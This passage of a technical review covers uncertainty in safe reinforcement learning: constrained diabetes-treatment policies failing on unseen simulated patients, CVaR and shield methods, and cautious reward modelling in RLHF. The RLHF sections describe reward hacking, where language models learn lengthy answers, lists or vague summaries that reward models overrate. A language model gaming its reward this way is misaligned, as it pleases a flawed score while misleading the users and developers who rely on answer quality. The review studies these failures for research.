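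These results support ERSAC as a way to learn from little data, but they don't test the paper's criticism of conflating the two kinds of uncertainty. No experiment holds the amount of data fixed and varies the randomness of the environment to see whether the sets stay the same size. The ensemble version of ERSAC also builds its sets from the same kind of critics as SAC-N, so changing the shape of the set can't remove any effect that randomness has already had on the critics' disagreement.

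The 90% ellipsoid gave slightly higher mean returns on these tasks than one covering every prediction, probably because it leaves out critics with extreme predictions and so avoids too much pessimism. In RACER's simulated rollover, however, the one critic whose prediction differed from the rest was correct.

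## Diabetes-treatment policies moved from one simulated patient to others

Rigter and colleagues tested 1R2R in the environments that had supplied its data, and the RACER car drove only on the course where it had trained. In practice, a policy often has to work in a different environment. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained diabetes-treatment policies on one simulated patient and tested them on others whose bodies respond differently to the same dose.

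### One patient for training, nine for testing

The simulator builds on the UVA/Padova model, a set of equations for how the body absorbs food and insulin. The US drug regulator accepts this model for simulated trials. The simulator has ten virtual children, ten adolescents and ten adults. Each patient can have type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump, or type 2 without one. Every five minutes, the agent can recommend a dose of fast-acting insulin, a meal, both or neither.

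The agent receives 14 numbers, such as a noisy glucose reading, the insulin still active from earlier doses and the time until the next planned meal. These don't include the patient's sensitivity to insulin or how quickly the patient absorbs food and clears insulin, so two patients with identical readings can need different doses. More data from one patient wouldn't show how another responds.

Kwon and colleagues compared eight algorithms for constrained reinforcement learning, which Queeney and Benosman call the most popular approach to safety in the field. At each step the agent incurs a cost as well as earning a reward, and training aims to

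maximise E[return] subject to E[C] ≤ d

where C is the total cost of an episode and d is a limit that the designers set. Here the cost comes mainly from glucose outside the range of 70 to 180 mg/dL, with lows costing more than highs, and d was 100.

Each algorithm trained a separate policy for every combination of age group and condition, always on patient 1 of the group. The policies then treated patients 2 to 10 without further training. One measure of success was time in range, the percentage of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180. The other was a risk index that rises as glucose moves towards either extreme. Its formula gives about 0 for a reading of 112, 7.7 at either edge of the range, and 22.5 for a reading of 50.

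| Algorithm | Time in range, training patients | Time in range, unseen patients | Change in points | Risk index, training patients | Risk index, unseen patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | −10.6 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −11.7 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | −12.7 | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | −10.4 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | −10.1 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
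| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | −8.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | −8.4 | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | +2.0 | 20.3 | 20.0 |

Seven of the eight algorithms kept the training patients in range more than 80% of the time with a risk index below 5, which Kwon and colleagues give as example safety requirements. None of the seven met either requirement on the unseen patients. Their time in range fell by 8.4 to 12.7 percentage points, or about two to three hours a day. The eighth, PCPO, controlled glucose badly in both groups, so its problem was training rather than transfer. The table doesn't give the constrained cost, but it probably rose too, since it penalises readings outside the same range.

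### Longer episodes and harder patients

Training episodes lasted one day and test episodes seven. The extra time for errors to build up probably doesn't explain the gap between the columns, because an appendix describes the results on the training patients as seven-day results too. Episode length could still have widened the gap if a policy's mistakes build up faster in an unfamiliar body. A comparison after one day would show whether it did.

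Patient 1 of each group may also be easier to treat than the other nine, which could easily happen by chance with only one training patient per age group. Training on patient 2 and testing on patient 1 would check this, but Kwon and colleagues report no such swap. There is indirect evidence that glucose can be controlled well in the unseen patients. With a runtime shield added, CPO kept glucose in range 95% of the time for those with type 2 diabetes and a pump.

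### A mean within the limit and a tail far outside it

The study shows that a constraint met in training doesn't necessarily hold for other patients. The eight algorithms limit expected cost and aren't tail-averse, so the results don't show that CVaR fails.

A policy can meet a limit on mean cost and still have high-cost episodes, even when conditions don't change. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) give the example of a policy with no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other 10. Its mean cost is 10, well under a limit of 25, but the worst tenth of its episodes average 100. They tested five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks with that limit, and the mean cost of the worst tenth of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit.

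Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), which often rolled the vehicle over in the RACER simulations, limits the tail of the cost distribution instead. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, constrained the CVaR of cost and found that this controlled risk better than methods based on expected cost. But *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which introduces a successor called ORAC, notes that WCSAC can fail to find a policy that satisfies its constraint in complex environments. Tetteh and Fleming found that WCSAC kept the tail within the limit on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, but not on Walker2d or Hopper.

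Their adaptation of ORAC kept every training run within the limit on three of those four robots. A version that penalised mean cost did the same on both robots they tried it on, so the tail penalty wasn't necessary there. On four crowded navigation tasks, none of the methods in their main comparison met the limit. Each policy was tested in the same kind of environment it was trained in, so anyone who moves a tail-averse policy to a new environment should first check whether it was tail-safe in the old one.

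### Tail-averse policies in altered environments

The clearest result in favour of risk-aversion comes from a pendulum task. *Risk-sensitive control as inference with Rényi divergence* (2024) trained a risk-averse version of soft actor-critic on a pendulum of length 1, then tested it on lengths of 1.25 and 1.5 without retraining. Policies with different degrees of risk-aversion had performed about equally well in training, but on the longer pendulums the more risk-averse policies lost less performance, and the risk-seeking ones became less robust. Better training performance therefore can't explain the difference. However, the result rests on one selected policy per setting and one very simple task, and the measure of risk isn't CVaR.

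*Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Ying, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) tested a CVaR constraint more directly. Its algorithm, CPPO, maximises the mean return while keeping the CVaR of the return above a threshold. The researchers trained simulated robots at normal mass and tested them at other masses. CPPO earned more reward than the alternatives, most clearly on Swimmer and Hopper. But it had already led at normal mass, with 183 against 122 for the best alternative on Swimmer and 3,145 against 2,726 on Hopper, so it may only have kept its existing lead. The test also measured only average reward, not falls or the worst episodes. An older CVaR method lost little reward when the mass changed, but it had earned only 55 on Swimmer and 1,039 on Hopper to begin with.

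Ying and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect robustness. They prove that a change in dynamics alters the mean return by at most

(2γ / (1 − γ)) × D × (V_max − V_min)

where V_max and V_min are the policy's values in its best and worst states, and D is the largest distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the old and new distributions of the next state. The CVaR constraint is meant to raise the value of the worst states and so narrow the gap between V_max and V_min.

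With γ = 0.99 the first factor is 198, so the bound allows a loss of almost twice the gap even when D = 0.01. In their experiment, the simulator is deterministic and a heavier robot ends up in a different state, so D is 1 and the bound is far too loose to explain the results.

Another study, *RE-SAC* (2026), found no clear advantage for its new algorithm, which treats outcome randomness and model ignorance as separate risks. The study compared it with three other algorithms on robots with altered mass, inertia or joint damping. The new algorithm had the highest return in 4 of 12 combinations of robot and alteration, and its average rank was 2.67. If all four algorithms were equally good, each would be expected to have the highest return in three combinations and an average rank of 2.5.

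Some claims of robustness rest on the constraint itself. *Generalizable Resource Scaling of 5G Slices using Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states that WCSAC adapts better than expectation-based methods to different traffic and network conditions because it can satisfy a CVaR constraint on service quality. This is a good reason to expect WCSAC to handle the kinds of traffic variation present in training. For new traffic, the CVaR theorem applies only if no outcome becomes more than 1/α times as probable as it was in training. *A Feasible Lyapunov Actor Penalty for Soft Actor Critic* (2026), which uses a CVaR constraint while a controller's input limits change, acknowledges that it cannot confirm such a bound during its training because the probability ratio is not observed.

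Few studies measure safety costs after a change in dynamics. Queeney and Benosman measured them, and *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (2023) uses the same design. A policy incurs a cost when, for example, a cart leaves its permitted stretch of track or a walking robot's joint moves too fast. Each policy gets ten runs in each altered environment. The worst tenth of ten runs is a single run, so this design can estimate a mean cost but gives very little information about the tail of the cost distribution.

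The diabetes benchmark would be a good place for the missing test, since its code is public and someone could add WCSAC to it. Patient 1's results vary with meals, sensor noise and errors in counting carbohydrates, but never with another patient's insulin sensitivity. A tail-averse policy would therefore help other patients only if its caution about variation within one patient also protected against differences between patients, which is quite possible. A policy that keeps glucose well above 70 because of noisy sensors would also give some protection when the next patient is more sensitive to insulin, though it would probably also cause more high readings.

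### Forecasting glucose before each dose

Kwon and colleagues propose a different remedy, a shield that checks the policy's recommendations while it runs. The policy itself stays the same. At each decision, the shield takes these steps:

1. Take the insulin doses that the policy considers most probable, and pair each with every meal size.
2. Forecast the patient's glucose over the next two hours for each pair.
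3. Lower the probability of any pair whose forecast falls below 80 mg/dL or rises above an upper threshold, which is set somewhat below 180.
4. Draw the recommendation from the adjusted probabilities.

Below 60 mg/dL, a fixed rule recommends carbohydrates and discourages insulin without using a forecast. Between 60 and 80 mg/dL, the shield makes no forecasts, because small forecast errors in that range led it to recommend food repeatedly.

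The forecasting model learns a set of glucose curves shared across patients and combines them using weights fitted to each patient's records. This gives the shield information about how the new patient responds, which more caution about patient 1 could not provide. Until there is enough patient history for a forecast, the shield applies only the fixed rules.

The shield usually helped. The table shows its effect on the unseen patients. Variability is the standard deviation of glucose divided by its mean.

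| Condition | Mean change in time in range, all eight algorithms | Worst result | Best result | Algorithms with higher variability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | +4.5 points | −0.2 (CUP) | +8.1 (PPO-Lag) | 0 |
| Type 2 with pump | +7.8 points | +2.0 (PCPO) | +14.2 (PPO-Lag) | 2 |
| Type 2 without pump | +4.4 points | +0.7 (TRPO-Lag) | +11.8 (CRPO) | 3 |

The paper gives an average gain of 6.1 points for type 1, but that figure fits the results only without CUP and PCPO, the two algorithms whose time in range fell slightly.

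A simpler shield, which follows a fixed rule of withholding insulin whenever glucose is below 100 and falling, shows why the forecasts are useful. For PPO-Lag on type 1 patients, it reduced low-glucose events from 13.3% to 3.5% but raised high-glucose events from 2.0% to 14.2%, and time in range fell from 78.7% to 73.2%. The forecasting shield reduced lows to 4.0% and raised highs only to 2.4%, and time in range rose to 85.8%.

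The forecasting shield did little to improve PCPO's policies, which were already poor. One reason is that the shield makes risky actions less probable but doesn't forbid them. The weakest penalty divides an action's odds by e⁵, or about 148. If a policy gives a risky dose a probability of 99.9% and a safe one 0.1%, the shielded policy still chooses the risky dose 87% of the time.

Among type 2 patients without a pump, variability rose by 4 to 5 percentage points for PPO-Lag, RCPO and TRPO-Lag. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to rescue meals, which raise glucose sharply. With TRPO-Lag, low-glucose events fell from 20.8% to 14.0%, but high-glucose events rose from 0.7% to 3.6%.

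The main tests also assume that patients follow every recommendation. When they followed only half, CRPO's average gain from the shield fell from 9.2 to 2.9 points, while PPO-Lag's fell from 5.6 to 5.0. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers tried several penalty strengths and reported results for the one with the best average time in range.

### A margin of 10 and errors of up to 30

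The shield comes with a theorem about low glucose. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the forecast stays no more than ε above the true glucose throughout the next two hours. If the shield permits only actions whose forecast stays at or above 70 + ε, then the true glucose stays at or above 70 with probability at least 1 − δ. (The paper writes α for δ, but this α is not the CVaR level.) The proof is simple arithmetic. For example, with ε = 10, if the forecast is at least 80 and at most 10 too high, the true value is at least 70.

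All the difficulty is in the assumption. The theorem turns a claim about the patient's safety into a claim about the forecasting model's errors, and someone still has to show that those errors are small enough. Kwon and colleagues chose a margin of 10 mg/dL because it is about twice the model's root-mean-square error of 4.4 on held-out days of simulated data. But on the unseen test patients, the mean absolute error was much larger, even after the model had adapted to each patient:

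| Age group | Type 1 | Type 2 with pump | Type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 30.0 | 20.0 | 19.1 |
| Adolescents | 16.3 | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| Adults | 12.8 | 8.1 | 8.4 |

In five of the nine groups, the average error alone exceeds the margin. This doesn't disprove the guarantee, since only overestimates matter for low glucose. But the theorem concerns the largest overestimate in two hours, which seems unlikely to stay below 10 most of the time for children with type 1 diabetes. Estimating δ requires knowing how often it does, which the paper doesn't report.

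The assumption also has to hold in each situation, not just on average. Suppose that 90 of 100 proposed doses are dangerous, and the model misclassifies 5 of those as safe but classifies the rest of the 100 correctly. Its accuracy is 95%, but a third of the 15 doses the shield permits are dangerous.

The guarantee covers only one decision at a time. A week contains 84 two-hour periods, so δ = 0.05 would still allow low glucose in about four of them. The guarantee doesn't cover decisions made when glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL, a range in which the shield makes no forecasts. It also doesn't cover doses the shield didn't check, or risky doses the policy recommends despite the penalty.

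The forecasting model is easier to test than the whole treatment policy. Researchers could compare its forecasts with the true glucose of patients outside its training data and count the overestimates of more than 10 mg/dL separately for each group, although nine patients per group may not include one who responds unusually. In a simulator, they can replay the same moment with every candidate dose, but with a real patient they can check only the forecast for the dose the patient took. The shield's choice also depends on the forecasts for the other doses. Kwon and colleagues warn that unannounced meals or acute stress could also invalidate the forecasts, and they leave explicit estimates of model ignorance to future work.

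## Cautious use of a learned reward in language-model training

The designers of the diabetes simulator could write a formula for dangerous glucose levels. Nobody has a formula for a good answer to a question, so developers of chatbots usually learn the reward from people. In this procedure, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A network called the reward model then learns to give each answer a score r, so that

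P(raters prefer answer 1 to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

A lead of 2 points means that raters should prefer the higher-scoring answer 88% of the time. Developers can then train the language model to write high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the original model, or draw n answers and keep the one with the highest score (best-of-n). An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and optimising harder for the score finds more of the overrated ones. Past some point, the score keeps rising while the real quality falls, which researchers call reward hacking or overoptimisation.

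*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes reward hacking as "decision-making under model misspecification". Researchers have tried to prevent it by using low quantiles of a predicted reward distribution and ensembles of reward models.

### What the raters disagreed about

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, replaced the single score with a distribution. In the simpler version, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer. Training maximises the probability of the choices that raters made, where the probability of preferring answer 1 is

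Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²))

and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If an answer sometimes beats very good alternatives and sometimes loses to very bad ones, the best fit is a large σ.

The spread represents what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, which is anything that influenced the raters but isn't an input to the network, such as who the rater was or which instructions the rater followed. The researchers state that the method does not try to model uncertainty from limited data, and that the spread can remain even with infinite data. The spread is therefore outcome randomness relative to what the network observes, like the car behind the building.

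They tested the method on a public dataset in which raters had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The network's input didn't show which half a comparison came from. They then took pairs of answers to harmful requests, one safe and one harmful, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer higher.

| Reward model | Training labels | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
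|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, no risk-aversion | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, 1% quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical distribution, no risk-aversion | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical distribution, 1% quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

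In the better version, ranking by the 1% quantile gave a rate of 13.4%, compared with 25.1% for the single-score model, but lowered accuracy by two points. These rates come from reward models ranking prepared answers, so they don't show how a chatbot trained on the quantile would behave.

The quantile helped because the training data already contained the conflict. The 1% quantile of a normal distribution is μ − 2.33σ. Suppose the safe answer has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while the harmful answer has a mean of 1, because it is more helpful, and a standard deviation of 1.5, because the two groups of labels disagree about it. The quantiles are −1.2 and −2.5, so the safe answer ranks higher. If every label had measured helpfulness, the harmful answer's standard deviation might also have been 0.5. Its quantile would then be −0.2, and it would rank above the safe answer.

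The measured spreads fit the explanation that the quantile recovered a warning already present in half of the labels. The normal version attributed 47% of the variation in scores to hidden context when trained on both kinds of label, but only 11% when trained on helpfulness alone. Applying the quantile to the helpfulness-only model would test the explanation directly, but the published comparison doesn't include that.

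Preference labels may not even determine which answer has the worse tail. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot where most users have high incomes and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes, and showing the information leaves each of them 1 point worse off than hiding it, but leaves each low-income user 20 points better off. If hiding it is worth 0 to everyone, the worst tenth of outcomes is −1 for showing it and 0 for hiding it. If hiding it is instead worth −20 to low-income users, and showing it is worth 0 to them, the worst tenth is −1 for showing it and −20 for hiding it. In both cases, users vote four to one against showing the information. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons can't always recover the average utility.

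Later papers use "uncertainty" in a reward model to mean different things. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) learns a spread from datasets in which several raters judged each comparison. *RewardUQ* (2026) assigns all the label noise to the choice formula, so any uncertainty left in the reward model is epistemic. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) tests one predicted spread as a measure of both label noise and epistemic uncertainty. The spread responded to deliberately reversed labels and was higher on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. This is better evidence for using spread as an alarm than the drone studies provided, but because the spread rises for either reason, a developer can't tell from it whether to collect more data.

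### Five reward models instead of one

An ensemble of reward models can reveal errors that differ between its members. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five models on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining their scores:

- the mean
- the lowest score
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores.

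A much larger reward model stood in for human raters, which made true quality cheap to measure. In the noisier version of the test, a quarter of the training labels were wrong, roughly the rate at which human raters disagree.

With best-of-n, the ensembles improved final quality over the average single model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Neither cautious rule showed any overoptimisation, even when choosing from 12,500 answers, but the plain mean did with noisy labels. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the problem but needed a small penalty for drifting from the original model to eliminate it. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably reduced quality.

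Coste and colleagues also say that using the lowest score works as long as at least one ensemble member does not overestimate the true reward.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found cases where this condition fails. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models, with five fine-tuning runs from each of five pretraining runs. The models had almost identical accuracy on familiar data, but two models from different pretraining runs picked different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time, on both the summarisation and chatbot tasks.

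This diversity improved the results. For online posts, summaries chosen by a single large reward model beat the original model's summaries 85.3% of the time, according to a still larger reward model. An ensemble whose members shared one pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and one whose members came from five separate runs raised it to 90%. More cautious ways of combining the members' scores were usually no better than averaging them.

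The ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. Eisenstein and colleagues identified five behaviors that language models learned in training and that every member of the ensemble rewarded. About 8% of the answers in the chatbot preference data contained lists, but after training against the ensemble the share was roughly 50%. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original post. When the reward measured factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

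The ensemble members agreed because they had all learned from the same comparisons, in which raters slightly preferred longer summaries, and each member extended that pattern to lengths far beyond the data. Young's eight small networks also agreed on a question their data couldn't answer, and the truck's ensemble needed random priors to avoid this problem.

These older results come from small models, and the reward models used for training had at most 3 billion parameters. More recent reward models still disagree. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten on the same data and found an average variance above 4 between their scores for the same answer. Some of this disagreement may be harmless, because two models make the same choices if their scores for every answer to a prompt differ by the same constant. Eisenstein and colleagues changed the training objective to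 remove these constants, because otherwise taking the lowest score across models makes no sense.

### An error that every model makes

Suppose raters skim long answers and consistently prefer them without checking the facts. Three reward models learn from these labels and then score three answers to a new question:

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Lowest | Mean − ½ variance | True quality |
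|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5.7 | 6 |
| Off topic | 12 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Long, with a serious mistake | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 2 |

The ensemble handles the off-topic answer well. That answer has a higher mean than the correct one, but both cautious rules rank it last because only Model 1 scores it far too high. The long answer ranks first under every rule, and a larger variance penalty widens its lead over the correct answer, from 3.3 points at λ = ½ to 3.7 at λ = 1.

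Label spread doesn't reveal the mistake either. The raters agreed with one another, so a distributional reward model could predict 9 for the wrong answer with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its 1% quantile would be 7.8, compared with 4.8 for the correct answer if that had a mean of 6 and the same spread. More comparisons from the same raters would make all these estimates more precise without correcting the mistake. The reward is misspecified because the models learn to predict what raters choose when they skim, while the developers want correct answers.

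A more sophisticated formula for caution has the same limit. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a single pessimistic score from a distribution of possible rewards:

r̃ = −β log E[e^(−r/β)]

The formula approaches the mean as β grows and the lowest score as β shrinks towards zero. In between, it is approximately the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. With β = 1, the three answers score 5.7, 4.0 and 9. If all the models give a score of 9, the formula returns 9 for every β.

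Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no statistic computed from the scores alone can identify a shared error. Write each model's score as the true quality q plus an error eⱼ. Now add any amount h to the quality and subtract it from every error:

(q + h) + (eⱼ − h) = q + eⱼ

In the example, the models would give the same three scores of 9 to an excellent answer that they rate correctly and to an answer worth 2 that they all overrate by 7 points. Only evidence from outside the ensemble, or an additional assumption, can distinguish the two cases.

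Shared errors also limit the value of adding models. If J models have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces the error variance only as much as J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent models would. With ρ = 0.5, five models reduce it as much as about 1.7 independent ones, and no number of models reduces it more than 2 independent ones would. Afrin and Shihab estimated that a real panel of four was equivalent to about 1.5. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly concludes that if the members of an ensemble share a bias, the trained policy converges, as the ensemble grows, to the one that is best for the biased average reward.

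In a test with school mathematics problems, Afrin and Shihab used five judges to choose among 32 answers from a small language model that got only about 3% of answers right. At least one of the 32 was correct for 37% of the problems, but the answer with the highest mean score was correct for only 10%. Ranking answers by their lowest score from any judge, or penalising disagreement between judges, gave 10.8%, which isn't a reliable improvement. Compared with single judges, the full panel clearly reduced overestimation of the chosen answer, but it raised the share of correct choices by only 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). A developer who tracks only overestimation would therefore overstate the benefit of using several judges.

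### CVaR of a learned score

More recent work applies tail-aversion to the scores from an existing reward model. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) gradually restricts training to the lowest-scoring episodes in each batch to reduce harmful outputs, "particularly rare but significant events". On movie reviews and online comments, the resulting models scored higher than models trained with ordinary RLHF, especially on the most negative prompts.

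The tail here, unlike those discussed so far, comes from variation in the prompts and from the model's sampling of its own words. The environment adds no randomness, because each new state is simply the old text plus the next word. The CVaR theorem still offers some protection. If hostile prompts become up to 1/α times as common as in training, the mean score stays at or above the CVaR. But the adversary in the theorem changes how often each prompt and answer occurs, not the score that the reward model gives them, so an answer whose score is too high keeps that score and stays out of the tail.

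In one of the paper's samples, the prompt calls a film awful and its plot stupid, then breaks off at "The acting". The risk-averse model continues "was fantastic and I loved" and goes on to say "I learned so much in college". This scored 0.69, compared with −1.50 for the ordinary RLHF model's continuation. The model produced the positive sentiment that the task rewarded, but the tail of a sentiment score doesn't measure whether a review makes sense.

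Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, let the user choose α after training. For each prompt, their model maximises the CVaR of the scores of its own possible answers. The main tests used a language model with 70 million parameters and a separate network that scored harmlessness, where higher is safer:

| Training | Worst 20% of answers | Worst 80% of answers |
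|---|---|---|
| None | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| Earlier CVaR method, α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Earlier CVaR method, α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Adjustable α | 8.54 | 9.19 |

Training the model to be cautious about the worst outcomes greatly improved its worst scores on the learned reward, and one model with an adjustable α did as well as several models each trained for a single α. Liu and colleagues warn that optimising a learned score "may introduce reward hacking or superficial improvements", so they had a separate language model judge safety as a cross-check. It also rated their model far safer than the untrained one and about as safe as the single-α models. The judge compared rival methods at each level of α, so its results don't show how much safety came from choosing a lower α. They recommend that high-stakes services restrict users to a validated range of α and add external filters and human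 oversight.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) contains the most strongly worded safety claim, that comparing entire cost distributions enables "direct control over tail risks and potential out-of-distribution failures". Its method, RAD, uses a learned cost model to predict how harmful each answer is, and trains a language model to have lower predicted costs than a reference model across the quantiles of the cost distribution. The designer can give extra weight to the high-cost tail. According to that cost model, the CVaR version of RAD gave safe answers 97% of the time, compared with 93% for a method that limits only the mean cost.

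Chittepu and colleagues also tested the models on unfamiliar harmful requests, with GPT-4o-mini as an independent judge. The table compares several versions of RAD with the method that limits mean cost. The remaining comparisons were ties. The ranges are standard deviations over three training runs.

| Weighting of the cost distribution | Judged less harmful | Judged more harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 38.0% ± 6.9 | 39.8% ± 8.4 |
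| CVaR | 28.6% ± 7.8 | 24.9% ± 6.6 |
| Wang | 24.7% ± 1.7 | 25.5% ± 8.1 |
| Exponential | 28.0% ± 6.1 | 19.9% ± 2.2 |
| Power | 30.4% ± 2.0 | 20.7% ± 2.7 |

The power weighting's convincing lead is evidence that emphasising the tail can help with new requests. The CVaR version's lead is smaller than the variation between runs, and the Wang weighting, which also emphasises the tail, has no lead. The requests were new, but the harms may have been of kinds the cost model had already learned to recognise. "Direct control" therefore describes the predicted costs on the training prompts, and whether it extends further depends on the cost model.

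Other recent methods lower the reward itself where it may be wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces a reward's influence according to both rater disagreement and model ignorance, so an answer with little of either keeps nearly its full reward. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes the reward model to be pessimistic and concludes that developers can then drop the penalty for drifting from the original model, though Coste and colleagues still needed a small penalty. Dropping the penalty removes a safeguard that works even when nobody knows which answers the reward model overrates.

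Eisenstein and colleagues recommend measures that represent distance from the preference data, and two later papers take steps towards this. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty for unusual answers before choosing the best of n answers. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) shows that its regularisation is equivalent to planning for the worst plausible reward, assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of features the network already extracts. If those features don't capture whether a claim is true, no choice of weights can represent the reward the developers want. A distance measure could probably flag a summary far longer than any in the data. It would be less likely to flag lists, because 8% of the recorded answers contained them and no single list looks unfamiliar.

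Human scores can provide the outside evidence that Afrin and Shihab's proof requires. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) calibrates machine scores against human ones to keep CVaR below a chosen limit. On held-out data, the measured CVaR stayed within the limit even when the correlation between human and machine scores was only 0.57. This method checks the tail that people rated, but it would miss the long answer's mistake if the raters had also skimmed the answer.

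## What evidence a safety claim needs for each kind of uncertainty

To check a predicted tail, a developer needs evidence other than the prediction. For random outcomes, that evidence is a count of failures in new episodes. The count provides little evidence about situations missing from the data, changed conditions or a faulty objective, so each of these needs its own test. The limits in the first three rows below hold with 95% confidence.

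| Source of danger | Test | What a good result still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome randomness | Run fresh episodes and measure the tail | No failures in 1,000 episodes: a true failure rate of up to 0.3% |
| Model ignorance | Withhold regions of the data, then return them | An alarm that works in ten regions out of ten: failure in up to 26% of such regions |
| Distribution shift | Test in new environments | Nine safe environments out of nine: up to 28% unsafe |
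| Misspecification | Compare forecasts with real outcomes and rival models | Fewer than five bad surprises in 250 forecasts, where 2.5 are expected: a 13% chance of this result even if the true rate is three times the promised one |

### Fresh episodes and the rule of three

If an agent completes n independent episodes without a failure, the credal planner's formula for clean records, with a cut of 0.05, gives the 95% upper limit on its failure rate:

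p̄ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the failure rate were p̄, n trials would have only a 5% chance of producing no failures. Medical researchers call the approximation p̄ ≈ 3/n the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30, and advises readers of a claim that a drug caused "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. Testers of an agent should ask the same questions, since a simulator that stops an episode while the car is still skidding will miss any crash that follows.

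*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule also applies to subgroups. If only 50 of 1,000 clean drives were at night, the limit for night driving is about 6%, not 0.3%. For 99% confidence, a team can replace 0.05 with 0.01 in the formula, which changes 3/n to about 4.6/n. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends being flexible about the confidence level in small early trials.

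Some failures happen whatever the agent does. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a plan to follow 1,250 patients who received a painkiller. If none of them developed liver problems, the upper limit on the rate would be 2.4 per 1,000. But about 16 cases would be expected in such a group even without the drug, so the plan included a comparison group of similar size. A driving agent needs a comparison too, because other cars will sometimes run into it.

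The test must also use episodes that nobody used to train the policy or choose its settings. Suppose a team tests 20 policies on 1,000 episodes each, and every policy has a true failure rate of 0.3%. Each policy has about a 5% chance of showing no failures, so there is a 64% chance that at least one shows none. If the team picks that policy, it should test the policy again on new episodes.

### A lower bound on the measured CVaR

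Estimating a tail takes far more data than estimating a mean. With 1,000 episodes, the estimate of CVaR at 1% averages only the worst ten. Suppose a drive returns −20 if it ends in a collision and 5 otherwise, and collisions happen on average once in 200 drives. The true CVaR at 1% is −7.5. About 93% of 1,000-drive tests will contain between 2 and 9 collisions, giving estimates from 0 to −17.5.

A developer can get a bound that allows for this from the formula behind the dual form of CVaR. Choose a return z₀ before the test, and let L be the lowest return possible. Count the episodes that return less than z₀, and let p̄ be the 95% upper limit on their true frequency. Then, with 95% confidence,

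CVaR_α(Z) ≥ z₀ − (p̄/α)(z₀ − L)

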